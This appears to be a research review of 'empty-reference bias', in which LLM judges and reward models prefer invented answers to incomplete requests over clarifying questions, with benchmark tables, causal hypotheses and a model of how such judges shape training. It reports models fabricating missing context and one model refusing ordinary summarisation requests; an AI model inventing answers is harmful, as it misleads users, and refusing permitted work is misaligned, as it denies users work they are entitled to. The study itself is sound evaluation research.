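The direct evidence is two sets of scores, each out of 26, on the same 13 pairs. When Park and colleagues released EvalBiasBench in 2024, they tested 15 existing judges on it, including four reward models. Gu and colleagues tested ten LLM judges for the October 2025 version of their survey. The table covers judges as their developers released them, before anyone had tried to correct the bias.

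| Judge | Type | Park and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 50.0% (13) | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | General-purpose | – | 65.4% (17) |
| GPT-3.5 | General-purpose | 30.8% (8) | 23.1% (6) |
| Llama-3-70B | General-purpose | 65.4% (17) | – |
| Llama-3-8B | General-purpose | 61.5% (16) | 65.4% (17) |
| Llama-2-70B | General-purpose | 53.8% (14) | – |
| Phi-3-medium | General-purpose | 15.4% (4) | – |
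| Mixtral-8x7B | General-purpose | 3.8% (1) | 42.3% (11) |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose | – | 53.8% (14) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | – | 69.2% (18) |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | – | 73.1% (19) |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | – | 53.8% (14) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | – | 50.0% (13) |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking | Reasoning | – | 50.0% (13) |
| AutoJ-13B | Trained as a judge | 46.2% (12) | – |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Trained as a judge | 46.2% (12) | – |
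| Prometheus-2-8x7B | Trained as a judge | 30.8% (8) | – |
| PandaLM | Trained as a judge | 7.7% (2) | – |
| Eurus-7B | Reward model | 84.6% (22) | – |
| Starling-34B | Reward model | 84.6% (22) | – |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 69.2% (18) | – |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 | Reward model | 53.8% (14) | – |

The eleven LLM judges in the first column of scores were right 37% of the time on average, and the ten in the second averaged 55%. Only three models appear in both columns, so the averages are not comparable. Neither average is a failure rate for everyday use, because Park and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges go wrong on the incomplete requests that users send.

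### Which scores differ from guessing?

Under a forced choice, any score from 8 to 18 is compatible with guessing. Only three of Park and colleagues' LLM judges scored below that range: Phi-3 with 4, PandaLM with 2 and Mixtral with 1. All three would still be below chance if the two orders of each pair counted as one result, and none of them was used to select the pairs. PandaLM used its own prompt, but its score would be below chance even if that prompt allowed ties. One more wrong judgment would have put GPT-3.5 and the larger Prometheus 2 model below the range too. Among the reward models, Eurus and Starling were each right on 11 of the 13 pairs, just enough to count as better than chance.

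Gu and colleagues let the judges call a tie and counted ties as wrong, so the score expected by chance depends on how often a guessing judge would call one. If it never would, as the forced-choice thresholds assume, GPT-3.5 is worse than chance with 6 correct verdicts and o3-mini is better than chance with 19. If it would call a tie a third of the time, GPT-3.5 is no longer worse than chance, and six of the ten judges are better than chance, including o1-mini and Mistral-7B with only 14.

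The forced-choice thresholds are probably more accurate for most of these judges. Gu and colleagues also tested them on LLMEval², a set of 2,553 pairs that people had compared, and reported how often five of the judges called a tie when people had. GPT-4-turbo agreed on 30% of those ties, DeepSeek R1 on 18% and Gemini 2.0 thinking on 13%. Judges that so rarely call a tie on evenly matched responses would probably call few on EvalBiasBench, where one response is meant to be clearly better. The exception is o3-mini, which agreed on 42% of the ties, so some of its seven failures may have been ties.

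Even so, o3-mini's result is weak evidence that it can do the task. Its score only just reaches the threshold, and if ten judges were all guessing, the chance that at least one would score 19 or more is about 14%.

### Strong judges do worst on these pairs

GPT-4o was right in 13 of 26 judgments on empty-reference bias, which looks like guessing and is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But on the other five biases combined, it was right in 126 of 134. Five other strong judges show the same pattern.

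| Judge | Empty-reference pairs | Other five biases combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 26 (50%) | 126 of 134 (94%) |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking | 13 of 26 (50%) | 125 of 134 (93%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13 of 26 (50%) | 123 of 134 (92%) |
| o1-mini | 14 of 26 (54%) | 120 of 134 (90%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17 of 26 (65%) | 120 of 134 (90%) |
| o3-mini | 19 of 26 (73%) | 120 of 134 (90%) |

All six judges score lowest on the empty-reference pairs. Thirteen pairs are too few to show whether GPT-4o does better or worse than random guessing, but enough to show a gap this large. If GPT-4o's true accuracy here were also 94%, and each pair counted only once, it would get six or more of the 13 wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. The gap for o3-mini is small enough to be luck.

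These pairs are harder than the rest for judges that have largely overcome the other biases, but not for every judge. Starling was right in 22 of 26 judgments on these pairs but in only 4 of 34 on length bias, and Llama-2-70B was right in 14 of 26 on these pairs but in none of the 34 on length bias.

A judge's general strength is a weak predictor of how it will do on these pairs. Within the Llama 3 family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the number of correct judgments on the other five biases from 66 to 103 out of 134, but only from 16 to 17 out of 26 on empty references. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.4 across Park and colleagues' eleven LLM judges and about 0.3 across Gu and colleagues' ten. With so few judges, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from zero.

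One comparison favours stronger models. In the survey, GPT-4-turbo was right 17 times and GPT-3.5 only 6, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, was right 18 times and Llama-3-8B 17, so GPT-4 was not well ahead of the other models on these pairs, although Gu and colleagues describe it as well ahead on every dimension they measured.

The reward models averaged 73% correct, better than the LLM judges, but again the strongest model did not do best. FsfairX had the highest average of the four on RewardBench, the general reward-model test that preceded RewardBench 2, but the lowest score here, with 7 of the 13 pairs correct. The difference between 7 and 11 could be chance, and the two high scores still need checking with the matched control.

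### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were not clearly better at noticing that the text to be summarised was missing. The four that Gu and colleagues tested got 13, 13, 14 and 19 judgments right, an average of 57%. GPT-4-turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, which don't reason in this way, got 17 and 18 right. Any of these differences could be chance.

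The scores show no clear gain from reasoning, but they don't rule out a substantial one. A tester comparing two judges would need about 160 independent judgments from each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 70%. The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that reasoning caused it.

A cleaner comparison uses the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, testing three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench and showing each pair of answers in both orders. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 79% to 90%. Most of the gain came from problems that need reasoning and from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 60% to 79%.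 The smallest model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat comparisons even with reasoning on.

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the responses or adding a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. Reasoning made the model more consistent in all six tests. In the test that made the worse response longer, reasoning raised consistency from 74% to 83%. This is good evidence that reasoning helps judges ignore distractions, at least in small models. But none of the tests involves a request with missing input, and a judge that ignores distractions may still fail to notice that input is missing.

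The safety results are weak evidence that reasoning may not help as much on empty-reference pairs. Many safety pairs are a little like empty-reference pairs, because the better response doesn't do what the user asked. On the safety pairs, reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on model size. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model written criteria for safety raised its accuracy by 11 points, from 84% to 95%. But refusing a harmful request is different from asking for a missing article, and the criteria described what a correct refusal looks like, so these results may not apply to empty-reference pairs.

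### One model, two very different scores

Mixtral-8x7B was right in 1 of 26 judgments in one study and 11 of 26 in the other. Taken alone, the first result would be the strongest evidence of empty-reference bias in any judge, and the second would be consistent with guessing. Both studies used the same pairs and had the model give its most probable output, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the researchers ran the test.

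Mixtral did better in the survey than in Park and colleagues' study on all six biases, not only empty references, with 97 correct judgments out of 160 against 54. Llama-3-8B was right in 82 of 160 in both studies. GPT-3.5 was right in 72 in one and 80 in the other, but the studies may not have used the same version, because Park and colleagues name one release in their text and another in their tables.

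The prompt and the answer format are the most likely causes. Park and colleagues' prompt allowed only two replies. If Mixtral often gave other replies and these were marked wrong, its score would be lower in every category, which matches the results. Allowing ties can't explain the improvement on its own, because a tie earned no credit in the survey.

Hardware could also have made a difference. Gu and colleagues ran the open models on a machine with a 40 GB graphics card, which is too small to hold Mixtral at full precision, so they probably compressed it or kept part of it in ordinary memory. But compression tends to make a model less accurate, and Mixtral scored higher in this study.

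A change of ten judgments is larger than the six-judgment gap between the best and worst reasoning models. Each score therefore depends on the prompt and the way replies are read as well as on the model, so scores from the two studies cannot safely be compared. For instance, GPT-4-turbo's 17 and GPT-4o's 13 do not show that the older model judges incomplete requests better. Comparisons within one study are safer, and so is the finding that strong judges do worst on these pairs, because it compares each judge with its own results under the same conditions.

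### What about newer judges?

The newest models in the table, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, date from January 2025, and nobody seems to have published separate empty-reference scores for general-purpose models released since. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested newer judges, up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. One of them is RewardBench, whose 2,981 pairs fall into four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A judge could score very well on all four and still reward a summary of an article that was never supplied.

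The closest evidence on recent models is Lee and colleagues' experiment with black images, in which Gemini 3 Pro lowered its grades sharply but GPT-5.1 hardly did. Researchers have also recently studied whether judges are too generous in general. Those studies are indirect evidence about empty-reference bias, because a judge that approves most fluent responses will probably approve fluent invented answers too.

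Several of these studies look at judges that have no correct answer to compare with, as happens when a judge grades a response to "Summarise this text" and there is no text. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) covers three languages. They first checked what the judges knew about the task they were grading, then how the judges' performance changed with the presence and position of a reference answer in the prompt. They conclude that judges can be too generous without one.

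*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar result for direct scoring. Twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong when a judge sees them alone. This would help an invented summary, but it might also help a clarifying response, so the result doesn't show which would score higher.

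*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports how much a judge improved when given the information it lacked. On one set of 500 pairs, its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The 0.919 is partly mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. In summarising, where many different summaries are acceptable, the reference led the judge to find fault with correct sentences, although the effect was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

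Stronger models are not reliably stricter judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares each judge's scores with the average across all judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were stricter than average towards every model they graded. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, even though the judges collectively rated it the strongest model. On another benchmark, MindEval, it was among the harshest, so a judge's leniency on one kind of request is a poor guide to its leniency on another.

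The most detailed of the recent studies, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), had 20 models explain why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the legal limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That was true, but a family that reduced its assets in response would be turned down again.

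Three LLM judges, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, each rated whether the reasons stated in 2,800 such explanations were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would help the applicant from those that wouldn't. In random pairs with one of each kind, the helpful explanation got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%.

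Most of the explanations did give a true reason, so some of the high ratings were deserved. But the judges were almost as bad at picking out those explanations (54% to 56% on the same measure), so they were approving nearly everything.

The same judges did much better when Arunkumar V asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna then ranked the helpful explanation higher 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B 67%. The judges differed widely only when the question directed them to the flaw. Three judges are too few to establish this as a pattern, but it fits the EvalBiasBench results, where GPT-4o's strength on the other biases didn't help it with missing text. The tasks still differ in an important way, because the judges of the denied requests were given the whole case and had to notice what an explanation left out, whereas a judge of "Summarise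 this text" has to notice that the request itself is incomplete.

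## Why would a judge prefer an invented answer?

Nobody has isolated the cause of empty-reference bias. The possible causes are the judges' training data, the wording of the judging prompt, a general preference for detailed and confident answers, a failure to notice that something is missing, and a failure to act on it after noticing. Little of the evidence comes from judges evaluating answers to incomplete requests, and the most direct evidence comes from the training of a single model.

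### What the training data reward

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 examples of scored or compared responses, which is the usual way to turn a chat model into a judge. The model's overall score on EvalBiasBench rose from 51% to 66%, but its score on the empty-reference pairs fell from 61.5% to 34.6%.

| Type of pair | Correct before training | Correct after training |
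|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 of 34 | 26 of 34 |
| Concreteness | 15 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Empty reference | 16 of 26 | 9 of 26 |
| Content continuation | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Nested instruction | 10 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Familiar knowledge | 14 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| All pairs | 82 of 160 | 106 of 160 |

The fall from 16 to 9 could be luck. Two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time if all the judgments were independent, and more often if they weren't. The starting score seems fairly reliable, because Gu and colleagues got 17 from the same model. The contrast with the other five biases, where the model's correct judgments rose from 66 to 97 out of 134, is harder to attribute to luck. Even if each pair counts only once, chance would produce a contrast this large less than 2% of the time. The training clearly made the model a better judge in general, but the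 improvement didn't extend to requests with missing text.

About 164,000 of the examples (61%) come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the scoring, although Park and colleagues call the examples human preference data. People labelled most of the rest. GPT-4's scores may be unreliable for requests that cannot be answered, since GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o got only 17 and 13 of the 26 judgments right. If the version that scored UltraFeedback was no better, it will often have scored invented answers higher. Park and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in the training sets of earlier judges, so those judges may have learned to favour its style. GPT-4 tends to write at length, and a model can write far more in an invented summary than in a request for the missing text.

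Incomplete requests may also be too rare in the data for a judge to learn how to handle them. The judge would then generalise from complete requests, where a response that does the task is nearly always better than one that asks a question. That rule fails on a request like "explain like im 5" when the user hasn't included anything to explain.

Human labels could have a similar effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that human annotators in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty, although they didn't favour expressions of confidence. A reward model had the same bias, giving uncertain wording an average score of −1.86. Clarifying questions have a further disadvantage because their benefit comes one message later. An annotator who compares only the first replies sees an explanation in the other response but no benefit from the question.

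*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes a way around this. Simulated users answer the clarifying question, and the label depends on which response leads to the answer that each annotator expected. Ties go to the direct answer, so that models don't learn to ask needlessly. Under this scheme, the story about cancer cells would lose to "What would you like me to explain?" unless the annotators wanted such a story. But the problem it addresses is only suspected, because nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary annotators mark down a response for asking for a missing text.

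Preference data don't always produce the bias, since the four reward models also learned from such data and averaged 73% on these pairs. Park and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit from training that directly widens the gap between the good response and the bad one, whereas an LLM judge learns to generate the right words. The particular examples also matter, since the same Llama model reached 24 of 26 when Park and colleagues added 8,500 corrective pairs to its training data.

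A quick first test would be to search the 268,000 examples for incomplete requests and count how often the invented answer got the better label. A researcher could then train three copies of one model on data that differ only in about a thousand incomplete requests. The clarifying response would be labeled better in the first copy's data and the invented answer in the second's, while the third's would leave these requests out. If the third copy turns out as biased as the second, a shortage of examples is enough to cause the bias, and GPT-4's labels need not be the cause. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run could give an unusual result by chance.

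### The judging prompt

Park and colleagues, using a prompt from LLMBar, told the judge to "select the best output for the given instruction", which presupposes that the instruction can be carried out. The prompt's first rule favors an output that "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction". A clarifying response doesn't execute the instruction at all, so the word "honestly" doesn't count in its favor. The second rule, against adding or leaving out anything, counts against both responses to "explain like im 5".

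A judge could reasonably decide at this point that neither response is good, but the prompt forbids this: "Do NOT say both / neither are good." The judge must then use the next criteria in the first rule, such as accuracy and level of detail, which favour the invented answer unless the judge has realised that there was no story to explain.

For training pairs about safety, Park and colleagues changed the prompt to say that an output should execute the instruction "safely and harmlessly" and should not help with a request in a potentially harmful way. This wording favours a response that declines a dangerous request, but the general prompt has no rule favouring a response that declines because the text is missing. About 46,000 of the 72,000 fine-tuning pairs had the safety wording. The model may have learned that declining can win only when the prompt mentions harm. This is a guess, though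 it would fit the fall to 9 of 26.

The prompt could also help explain why strong judges do worst on these pairs. In most EvalBiasBench pairs, only one response carries out the instruction, so a judge that applies the first rule literally will choose correctly. On the empty-reference pairs, applying it literally favours the invented answer. GPT-4o follows instructions well, which may be why it got 94% of the other judgments right and only half of these.

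The published scores neither confirm nor refute this. The change in test conditions between the two studies seems to have affected Mixtral a lot but Llama-3-8B hardly at all. The strong judges in Gu and colleagues' survey also did worst on empty references, even though they could call a tie, so being forced to pick a winner can't be the whole cause. The reward models, which don't read a judging prompt, did better on average, but they were also trained differently from the LLM judges.

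Changing the prompt while keeping the judge and the pairs fixed would better test whether the prompt causes the bias. One version could drop the rule about executing the instruction, another could allow "neither", and a third could do both. Each version should also be run on the same pairs with the missing text restored. If the prompt causes the bias, the changes should make the judge choose the clarifying response more often when the text is missing, but not when it is restored.

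### Detail, confidence and hedging

Judges may prefer invented answers because those answers read better. They are usually specific and assured, while clarifying responses are short and sometimes tentative. Using an automated search, Lai and colleagues found that Mistral-7B preferred engaging, elaborate answers to direct ones, and also preferred comprehensive answers with extra information that wasn't strictly needed.

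*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measures how much a response loses by hedging. Part of its test, EMBER, consists of 823 pairs of responses to instructions, each with one right and one wrong response. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to the responses without changing their content, and people checked the results. Five judges then compared each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

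| Judge | Neither response hedged | Only the wrong one hedged | Only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 94.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 90.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 95.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 94.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 96.2 | 88.3 |

A few words of doubt lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% to slightly below guessing. But phrases of confidence didn't make the judges favor a response. All five judges were slightly more accurate when only the wrong response contained such a phrase than when neither response did. The judges preferred plain statements to both kinds of phrase, and the story about cancer cells consists of plain statements.

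Judges can still penalize hedged answers when they have the correct answer to compare with. In the other part of EMBER, judges marked answers to 2,000 factual questions against reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 95.0% and 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones. Human judges working on a sample of 100 questions were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones. They also had the reference answers, which may be why they didn't show the dislike of uncertainty that *Relying on the Unreliable* found in preference datasets.

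The effect of hedging is large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, those responses won only 22.8% of the time.

However, a hedged answer is still an answer, and a clarifying response often expresses no doubt, as in "What would you like me to explain?" The hedging penalty applies more obviously to "I'm not sure which article you mean, because I can't see one."

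The scores of strong judges also count against surface quality as the explanation. In the EMBER pairs, hedging the right response lowered GPT-4o's score by 5 points and Llama-3-8B's by 30, yet GPT-4o was no better than Llama-3-8B on empty references. DeepSeek R1 was right in all 28 judgments on concreteness bias and in 32 of 34 on length bias, but in only 13 of 26 on empty references. Training made Llama-3-8B much less susceptible to length and detail but did not improve its judgments on empty references. Surface quality better explains the results of a judge like PandaLM, which got 2 of 26 right on empty references, 4 of 28 on concreteness and none of 34 on length.

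The method in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* could be used to test directly whether style explains the preference for invented answers. For each bias, the paper took 500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a large set of human preferences, and changed one feature while keeping the quality of the responses fixed. It also controlled for length, except when testing length bias. The test of style would need two versions of each response. The invented answer could be detailed or bare, and the clarifying response could be a single short question or a friendly paragraph with examples of what the user might send. If style is the cause, the judge should switch to the clarifying response when the invented answer is bare and the clarifying response is the friendly paragraph.

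It would also help to know whether judges penalize questions themselves or the lack of an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) distinguishes two acceptable replies to an underspecified prompt: a clarifying question with no answer, and a reply that answers several interpretations. A judge that scores the second kind high and the first kind low is probably penalizing the missing answer, not the uncertainty. This test suits ambiguous requests better than missing texts, because nobody can list everything a missing article might contain.

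### Failing to notice the gap

A judge can't penalise an answer for inventing a news story if it hasn't noticed that the story is missing. The invented answer may make this harder to notice, because once the judge has read about scientists and mice, "explain like im 5" appears to have a subject. Zheng and colleagues found something similar with maths questions. GPT-4 could solve some of them alone, but after reading wrong answers to them, it misjudged those answers.

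The judge may also assume that the user attached a text that the transcript doesn't show. Some evaluation systems do strip attachments, so this isn't absurd. But the two responses themselves contain evidence about it. Suppose that a model asks for a text it already has only 2% of the time. When the text really is missing, suppose that it asks a third of the time, roughly the rate in *Wrong with Confidence*, and otherwise invents one. If the two responses are independent, the chance that the first summarises a text and the second asks for it is

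with a text: 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02

without a text: 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.22

The disagreement is about 11 times as likely if the text is missing. A judge that began with even odds should therefore put the chance that the user supplied a text at only about 8%. Only a judge that was more than 90% sure of an attachment beforehand should still think one likely after reading the responses. The 2% figure is invented, and a model that often fails to open attachments would change the result. Still, a judge that trusts the summary in such cases is usually overlooking good evidence that the text is missing.

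When asked to look for abstentions in *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o caught 77% of them, and 96% of its abstention labels were correct. But that task directs the judge to the response, while in empty-reference bias the fault is in the request. Lee and colleagues' experiment with images is closer to this case, and it suggests that judges miss an absent question more easily than a wrong one, although they could have noticed the blank and graded generously anyway.

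To find out why a judge prefers an invented answer, a tester could ask it whether anything is missing from the request, once before it sees the responses and once after. If the judge notices the gap only the first time, the invented answer has misled it. The tester could also repeat the comparison after telling the judge that the user sent one message and no attachments. A judge that had assumed there was an attachment should then switch to the response that asks for clarification.

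### Noticing the gap and rewarding the answer anyway

The remaining possibility is that judges detect, at least weakly, that something is missing and still choose the invented answer. All the evidence for this comes from models answering questions rather than acting as judges.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models 1,000 maths problems with a fault such as a deleted condition. They told the models in the prompt not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if the problem lacked information. On the faulty problems in the main comparison, the models still declined only 17% to 54% of the time. Some of the other responses invented the missing information. One, for example, added a $9.99 handling charge to the price of an appliance. In others, the model kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached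 the 10,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word).

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. For most models, more than half of the circling cases produced a correct "I don't know" at one of these points, as did a fair number of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But that question reveals that the problem has a fault, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had already found the fault, only that it could find it when told to look.

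Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the models' internal activations whether a problem was answerable. The probe became more accurate as the models reasoned, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. The models were also less confident in "I don't know" when they failed to decline. This suggests that they often had some information about the fault but gave it too little weight to stop them answering.

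*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer reveals that the question was faulty. The study ran five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. On Gemma 2 2B, the standardised gap in confidence was 1.00 between correct and wrong answers, but only 0.19 between wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, which is small enough to be chance.

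Wagner measured how well each signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The score is how often the signal correctly ranks a random pair, one of each kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers based on confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67, while probes of the models' activations scored 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware tend to be about different topics. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from recognizing the topic.

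A fairer test used real questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Confidence was nearly useless for detecting these (0.50 to 0.58), the words alone scored 0.59, and the probes scored 0.69 to 0.78. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. The models seem to have had some information about false premises that they couldn't use reliably, even when prompted.

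These results may not apply to judges. A judge reads somebody else's answer, so its confidence in its own answer isn't a factor. The nearest equivalent would be relying on how plausible a response sounds, which may be an equally poor guide to whether the request made sense. False premises are also harder to detect than missing texts. And Wagner didn't alter the activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed, so his probes show only that the activations contained the information.

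A similar experiment on a judge would train a probe on requests with and without the texts they refer to, then apply it to the cases where the judge chose the invented answer. The requests without those texts would need an unrelated passage of the same length, or the probe could succeed by measuring length. If the probe still detected the missing text in those cases, that would not show that the judge uses the information. To test that, the researcher could strengthen the signal in the judge's activations and see whether the verdict changed.

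### Which explanations fit best?

Training data is the best-supported cause, because Llama-3-8B's score on empty references changed with the data used to train it. The score fell to 9 of 26 after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached 24 when the data included the corrective pairs. This evidence comes from only one model, with a single run on each dataset. The judging prompt may also contribute, but nobody seems to have tested its rules on these pairs. Surface quality probably explains many of the weak judges' errors, but it can't be the main reason GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 fail, given how well they resist the influence of length and detail elsewhere.

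These causes can easily combine. When a judge is trained mostly on complete requests and prompted to reward execution, little leads it to check whether the request can be answered. If it doesn't check, the more detailed response has an advantage.

In any one verdict, a judge might either miss the flaw or notice it and not act on it, and which of these happens may vary from pair to pair. When a text is missing, it seems more likely that the judge didn't check than that it couldn't see the gap or chose to ignore it. The gap is plain from the request, and in Arunkumar V's study of denied applications, judges' accuracy rose from near chance to as much as 97% when the question directed them to the flaw. When the request contains a false premise, a judge may not know enough to find the fault even when it looks.

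## What does the bias do to the models being graded?

A judge with empty-reference bias can give too high a rank to a model that invents answers, and training on the judge's scores can make a model invent more. The effect on rankings is probably small, because few tests contain many unanswerable requests. The effect on training could be much larger. Nobody seems to have measured either effect directly.

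### Rankings hide the error

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a judge is right on 34.6% of unanswerable requests, which was Llama-3-8B's score after ordinary fine-tuning, and that such requests make up 5% of a test. Two models are equally good at everything else, but one always invents an answer to an unanswerable request and the other always asks for what is missing. The share of all comparisons that the inventing model wins is

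0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.654 ≈ 0.508

The model would win 47.5% of comparisons if the judge were always right, but the bias raises that to 50.8%. A tester could easily miss both the small deficit and the small lead. To have an 80% chance of telling the result from an even split, a tester would need about 33,000 comparisons at 50.8% and about 3,100 at 47.5%. On a test the size of MT-Bench, 5% is four questions.

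The tester could score the unanswerable requests separately. The inventing model wins 65.4% of those, and about 80 comparisons would be enough to detect this advantage. But the tester also has to know which response should have won, or the result will look like a strength of the inventing model.

### Training does not dilute it

The formula that reward models use to predict preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It makes the gap between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. In this example, the gap is

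ln(0.654 / 0.346) ≈ 0.64

A reward model that fits these verdicts will score the invented answer about 0.64 higher than the clarifying response. The other 95% of requests don't shrink that gap, because it occurs only on unanswerable requests. The table gives the gap for other levels of accuracy.

| Judge's accuracy on unanswerable requests | Comparisons won by the inventing model | Reward advantage of the invented answer |
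|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 52.3% | 3.22 |
| 34.6% | 50.8% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 65.4% | 49.2% | −0.64 |
| 84.6% | 48.3% | −1.70 |

The ranking hardly changes between the top and bottom rows, but the training signal changes direction at 50%. It is uncertain where a real judge falls in the table. Even the 34.6% could come from guessing, and a judge that guesses gives no training signal in either direction.

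GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate that the average push towards one of two kinds of response is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in their expected rewards, where *h* is the probability that the model gives that kind. So the kind with the higher expected reward always becomes more likely, however small the difference, and it gains fastest when the model is equally likely to give either kind.

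How far the model moves also depends on the penalty developers usually apply for drifting from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy under that reward multiplies the odds of inventing an answer by exp(0.64/β). A model that initially asks for clarification a third of the time would ask about 21% of the time after training with β = 1, and less than once in a thousand times with β = 0.1. Real training usually stops before it reaches that optimum, but a judge that is wrong only two times in three could still produce a model that almost never asks.

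### Do models really write such answers?

A judge can only reward inventions that models produce, and Park and colleagues doubted that their handmade ones were typical.

Some models in use often invent answers, at least when a question has a false premise. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. They gave it and three open models of similar size 110 questions with false premises, such as ones about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 ordinary questions as controls.

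| Model | Confident invented answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

Apple's model challenged the premise or declined in the other 30.9% of cases. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of the control questions, so it wasn't declining out of general caution. But when Pandey and colleagues asked it to summarise 310 texts, it refused 18.4% of the requests, while the other models refused none. A model can therefore invent answers to unanswerable questions and also refuse to summarise a text it has been given.

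The comparison between models is less reliable than the figure for Apple's model alone. Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to produce structured output, while the others ran through a hosted service. Changing how the other models sampled their answers moved the rates by at most 3.5 points, but the difference in setup remained. An answer also counted as a confident invention only if the model rated its confidence at least 80 out of 100. Apple's model gave an average rating of 98.8 on factual questions, so nearly all its inventions would count, while the threshold may have excluded some of the other models' inventions.

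These cases involve false premises rather than missing texts. *AbstentionBench* includes something closer to the narrow sense of the bias. It takes questions from three maths and science tests and deletes everything before the final question, which leaves requests like "How many apples does she have left?" Reasoning models often made up the missing context. Liu and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models sometimes invented the condition that a faulty maths problem lacked. So models do produce invented answers like the handmade ones in EvalBiasBench, although nobody seems to have checked how closely they match in style.

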